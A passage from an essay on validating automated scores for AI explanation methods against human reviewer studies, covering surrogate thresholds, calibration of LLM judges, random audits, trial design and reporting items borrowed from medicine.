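The team uses the corrected numbers to accept a new method on its score alone if the probability that it brings no benefit is below a set threshold. It rejects the method if the probability of a benefit is below the same threshold, and otherwise tests it on people.

In the example, suppose the average effect is zero on both measures and the true R² is 0.6. The expected gain in the catch rate is then 0.355 points for each point of measured gain in the score (38.7/109, where 109 is the variance of the measured score effects). The true gain has a variance of 25 − 38.7²/109, or 11.2, around this expectation, so its standard deviation is 3.35 points. To keep the risk of no benefit at or below 5%, the expected gain must be at least 1.645 × 3.35, or 5.5 points. That requires a measured score gain of at least 5.5/0.355, or about 15.5 points.

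This is a surrogate threshold effect that also allows for noise in the new method's score. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the earlier 1.96 because we now use a one-sided risk of 5% instead of a two-sided 95% interval. The table gives the threshold for other values of R², with everything else the same.

| True R² | Score gain needed | Share of new methods accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 points | Practically none |
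| 0.3 | 28 points | Under 1% |
| 0.6 | 15.5 points | 7% |
| 0.9 | 8 points | 22% |

With an R² of 0.1, a method would have to beat the average by more than five standard deviations to be accepted without a human test. Even with an R² of 0.6, the team accepts 7% of methods, rejects 7% and has to test the remaining 86% on people. Tolerating a 20% risk would lower the threshold to about 8 points and let 45% of methods skip the human test. A team that forgot to correct for noise would set the threshold at 28 points, as if the true R² were only 0.3, and would test almost every method on people.

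The example uses only the catch rate. A real study would repeat the calculation for false alarms, or use d′ or a weighted sum of misses and false alarms as the outcome.

The rule guarantees the target risk only if the team knows the true variances and covariance, which in practice the team has to estimate. When Schultzberg simulated sets of 100 past changes with a target risk of 5%, the average risk among accepted changes was 3.3%, but the risk exceeded 5% in one set out of five and reached 17% in the worst set. With 400 past changes per set, 6% of the sets exceeded the target.

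A hidden subgroup did more damage in another simulation, where one change in five followed a weaker and less favourable relationship between score and outcome. The estimate of R² was almost perfectly accurate, but 26% of the accepted changes brought no benefit, compared with a target of 10%. Explanation methods that make reviewers careless could form such a subgroup, and their scores would not distinguish them from other methods.

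### Predicting methods left out

Before relying on the fitted line, researchers should check that it predicts the effects of methods not used to fit it. They can leave out one method, fit the line to the rest, predict the omitted method's effect on reviewers, and compare the prediction with the measured effect. Manyara and colleagues call this kind of check essential, along with tests on trials that appear after the model is complete.

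If the predictions are sound and you plot the actual effects against the predicted ones, the fitted line should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope of 0.5 would mean the differences between methods are half as large as predicted. A negative intercept would mean the methods generally help reviewers less than predicted from their scores.

Leaving out one method and checking its prediction proves little, though the check becomes informative with dozens of methods. In the worked example, a new method's measured effect should fall within about 12 points of its prediction 95% of the time, and much of that range is noise in the human result. A method with a predicted gain of 7 points could therefore show a loss of 4 without contradicting the line.

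A harder test is to leave out a whole family, for example by fitting the line to descriptions of SAE features and predicting the effect of natural-language autoencoders. If the prediction fails, the researchers have defined the class too broadly. Even if it is right on average, it can be badly wrong for a small subgroup.

### The rule applied to headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on real experiments by Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. After exclusions, 183 comparisons remained. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and Schultzberg tested whether a better rating predicted more clicks.

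Both measurements were fairly precise, with a κ of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, so noise could not have hidden a strong link. The corrected R² was 0.023. To skip the test with people, a headline would have had to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale, so under the rule, all 183 had to be tested with people.

The result is weak evidence about automated ratings in general, because the language model rated clarity while the website's goal was clicks, and a vague headline may attract more of them. It does show that applying the rule can lead to no changes being accepted when the evidence is poor. The paper has no other real data, so there is no example yet of accepting changes under the rule that later proved beneficial.

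### Audits after adoption

Once a team accepts high-scoring methods without testing them, it stops learning whether those methods improve oversight. Reviewers then test only the methods with middling scores, and the link between scores and oversight outcomes can weaken among the highest-scoring methods without those tests showing it. Optimisation is also most likely to break the link among those methods.

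In Schultzberg's simulation of this, changes with very large score gains began to do worse for users from the seventh round on. The company still released about 19 of every 150 candidates in each round, and 31% of those released brought no benefit, a share that was supposed to be 10% under the rule. A statistical alarm on the changes that still went to live tests detected the problem in fewer than 2% of runs.

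The remedy is to test a random sample of the accepted changes on people anyway. When the company audited 40% of them, the same kind of alarm detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically within four rounds. The sample has to be random, or it won't represent the rest of the accepted changes. The new version can go into use while the test runs, so the audit needn't delay anything.

Schultzberg does not specify the best audit rate, but notes that a team with few acceptances needs a high rate to learn anything. A team that adopts two explanation methods a year should probably test both, and may also want to test a few rejected methods in case the score undervalues some of them.

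Auditors tend to look at results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 audits, recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every case. All the intervals in an audit contained the true value in only 54% of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated looks achieved this in more than 99%, but they are wider, so reaching a verdict takes longer.

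### Calibrating a cheap judge

A related approach needs fewer experiments but some human judgements for every new method. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, have a cheap language model grade every output and a more trustworthy judge grade a small random sample of them. They then fit a curve that predicts the judge's grade from the model's. The curve never falls as the model's grade rises, and it can account for the answer's length, since language models often favour long answers. They apply the curve to all the outputs, average the results, and correct that average by the curve's mean error on the sample.

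They tested this on five chatbots and 4,961 prompts. With the better judge grading only 5% of the outputs, the method ordered 99% of chatbot pairs correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of having the better judge grade everything. Averaged over smaller samples and other settings, it ordered 94% correctly. Raw grades from the cheap judge already ordered 91% correctly, so the ranking improved only modestly. The estimates improved more. Confidence intervals from the raw grades never contained the true average, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

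The better judge in this experiment was GPT-5, not a person, so the results show that one language model can predict another's grades. People may be harder to predict. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) studied how workers rate AI output on tasks from their occupations, and found that adding a language model's scores to the human ratings made the estimates only slightly more precise. Software for such corrections is easy to get. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) shows a standalone tool that corrects a comparison of three models using 25 human labels and 80 test items per model.

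Landesberg and Narayan check the curve on each new system, which is the most useful part of their method for oversight. They collect 50 to 200 new labels and test whether the curve's average error is still zero. If it isn't, they fit a new curve or decline to report a figure. Of the five chatbots, four either passed the check or supplied the data for the curve. The fifth, which they had told to be unhelpful, failed because the curve overrated its answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

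The same check would reveal the bad prediction for the new tool in the worked example of the surrogate paradox. A curve fitted to the old tool predicts that reviewers will catch 64% of errors with the new one, but they catch 49%. With 100 human judgements of wrong answers, the team would have about an 87% chance of detecting that gap, or about 59% with 50. Showing directly that the new tool is worse than the old one (49% against 55%) would take about 1,100 wrong answers for each tool. The check needs far fewer judgements because the prediction is so far off, but it shows only that the team can't trust the prediction. If the curve were wrong by only 5 points, the team would need more than 700 judgements to notice.

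The check can also pass when it shouldn't, because it tests only the average. An explanation method might help reviewers more than predicted with easy errors and less than predicted with hard ones, and the two would cancel out. Landesberg and Narayan recommend separate checks for important subgroups.

Calibration is especially necessary when a language model does the scoring, because its accuracy can depend on what it reads. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three language models that judged whether AI agents had completed web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Schultzberg shows that even a small difference in a judge's accuracy between two versions can reverse a comparison. If a judge recognises 90% of good outputs from the old version and 87% from the new one, a real improvement of 2 points can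 appear as a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more outputs won't help, because the judge will make the same mistake on those too. A team that compares terse explanations with long ones should therefore have people check a random sample of both.

### Running the human experiments

All of this depends on experiments with people, which are hard to run well. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run human uplift studies. Most of these studies were randomised trials that gave one group access to a language model, and they covered subjects such as biological risk and software engineering. Much of the advice also applies to studies of explanations, although none of the reported themes is specifically about them.

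Several interviewees had trouble keeping the treatment constant. One described a model that began refusing requests partway through the study, after an update the researchers couldn't undo. An oversight study can avoid most of these problems by saving the model's answers and the explanations in advance, so that every reviewer sees the same text.

Contamination is harder to prevent. People in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but a reviewer without explanations can paste the answer into a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. The interviewees suggested locked-down laptops and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data. Reviewers who learn something from the explanations, such as that the model often confuses dates, may also tell colleagues in the control group.

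Participants know whether they have an AI tool, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. When the tool provides explanations, researchers can partly control for this by giving the control group explanations taken from other answers. Skill with AI also varies between people and changes quickly. One interviewee expected complete novices to gain little from a model that might help them six months later. The results of a two-year validation study may therefore no longer apply to current reviewers by the time it ends.

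The studies had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. That many people can be enough for an oversight study because each reviewer can judge many answers. With 55 people in each group and ten wrong answers per person, a study would have 550 judgements per group, well above the 200 in the worked example. It is hard to recruit 110 doctors or fraud analysts, though. One researcher who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

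### What to report

Manyara and colleagues drew up 11 reporting items for drug trials whose main endpoint is a surrogate. Most of these items have a natural equivalent for a paper that promotes an explanation method because of its score.

| Item for a drug trial | Equivalent for an explanation method |
|---|---|
| State that the main endpoint is a surrogate, and for what | State which oversight outcome the score stands for |
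| Give the evidence for the surrogate in this disease, population and treatment, or admit that there is none | Do the same for these errors, reviewers and explanation methods |
| Say whether the sample size allows for a surrogate threshold | Say whether the gain in the score exceeds a known threshold |
| Report every part of a composite endpoint | Report catches and false alarms separately, and each score in an average |
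| Discuss whether the trial could have detected harms | Say whether anyone measured reviewers' care, speed and false alarms |
| State plans to confirm the result on the outcome that matters | State when reviewers will test the method |
| Explain how others can get the data | Publish each method's effects on the score and on reviewers |

The item on harms matters because a surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands in for gets worse. In the BELLINI trial, the drug venetoclax delayed the progression of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but more patients died with it than without it. The investigators discovered this because they also recorded survival. An explanation study that records only whether people predicted the model's output could not detect a comparable harm.

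Manyara and colleagues want patients to know before they enrol that the trial relies on a surrogate. This item has no close parallel here, because scoring an explanation involves no participants. It might still be fair to tell reviewers when no one has tested the tool they receive on people.

Medicine's record suggests a checklist won't be enough. Among 109 trials from 2005 and 2006 with a surrogate as the main endpoint, only 34% of the reports discussed whether the surrogate was valid. In a survey of cardiovascular trials, only 27% of those that used a surrogate had a later trial to confirm the finding.

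### Evidence for each use

Only the most demanding use of a score requires the full validation study. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes evaluating medical language models in stages, like the phases of a clinical trial, and explanation methods could be evaluated in a similar way.

| Use of the score | Evidence needed first | Tests with people afterwards |
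|---|---|---|
| Debugging a method | The score drops when someone plants a defect or shuffles the explanations | None |
| Making a human study more precise | None beyond the study itself | The study is the test |
| Choosing which methods to test | A positive trial-level association, even an imprecise one | All chosen methods and a few low scorers |
| Training a method | The same, including versions from late in training | Regular tests of the latest version |
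| Replacing the test with reviewers | A corrected R², a threshold and good predictions for methods left out | Random audits |

The second use is the safest and probably the most neglected. Researchers who have human results for every method can use the scores to adjust for differences between the answers each group happened to see. If the scores are useless, they lose almost nothing, because their conclusions rest on the human results. Landesberg and Narayan treat this use as the fallback when stronger assumptions fail.

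Choosing which methods to test requires a less predictive score than replacing the test does. With an R² of 0.1, the threshold of 54 points is too high for any method to be accepted on its score alone. But that R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, which is enough to make a shortlist based on the score better than a random one.

### What if there are never enough trials?

Probably no one will run a hundred comparable experiments on explanation methods, and medicine often has a similar shortage of evidence. ISPOR's *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, guidance from a professional society for health economics, acknowledges that agencies often have to decide whether to pay for a drug before enough good trials exist, especially for rare diseases. Even so, according to the same guidance, US regulators based roughly three in five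 of their new drug approvals in the last two decades on surrogates.

The problem has stronger forms than cost. A hundred comparisons, with 200 wrong answers and 200 right ones in each of two groups, require 80,000 judgements. At two minutes each, that is about 2,700 hours, or a little over a year of work for one person. An AI company could afford this if ordinary reviewers could do the work, though perhaps not if it needed surgeons.

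Finding a hundred suitable methods is harder. Researchers could easily produce a hundred variants of one SAE, but the variants might affect reviewers too similarly to leave any differences for the score to predict. Researchers could widen the range by deliberately spoiling some explanations, as Baer and colleagues did with their highlights. But the line would then describe how reviewers respond to spoiled explanations, and a new method may have different faults. Methods that differ more naturally may not belong to one class, and by the time a hundred of them exist, the models and the reviewers will have changed.

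The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed common libraries of tasks to make studies by different teams comparable. They also pointed out that companies often introduce a product in phases, which creates a comparison group with little extra work. For example, a company could give a new explanation tool to half of its reviewers in March and the rest in June, plant known errors among the answers they review, and count how many each group catches in between. Upworthy ran tens of thousands of experiments because testing was part of its daily work.

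When data are scarce, ISPOR recommends Bayesian methods that borrow results from related treatments or diseases. An analysis of natural-language autoencoders could similarly start from what researchers know about SAE descriptions and give that knowledge less weight as new data accumulate. This works to the extent that the two kinds of tool are alike, and the danger of pooling different classes is a reason to borrow cautiously.

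AI agents can also supply trials quickly, as in AuditBench. Researchers could measure how well a score predicts agents' success, then run a smaller number of human trials to measure how well agents' success predicts people's. But uncertainty accumulates across the two predictions. If each had an R² of 0.6 and the score were related to human results only through the agents, the R² between the score and human results would be 0.36. In the worked example, that would raise the threshold from 15.5 points to about 24.

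None of these replies fully answers the objection, but for many teams this doesn't matter. A team choosing between two tools can detect a 10-point difference in the catch rate with just under 400 wrong answers per tool. That is far less work than validating a score, and the result applies to the team's own reviewers. Validation is worth the effort for groups that expect to compare many similar tools over several years, and they can begin by publishing both effects from every human test they run.
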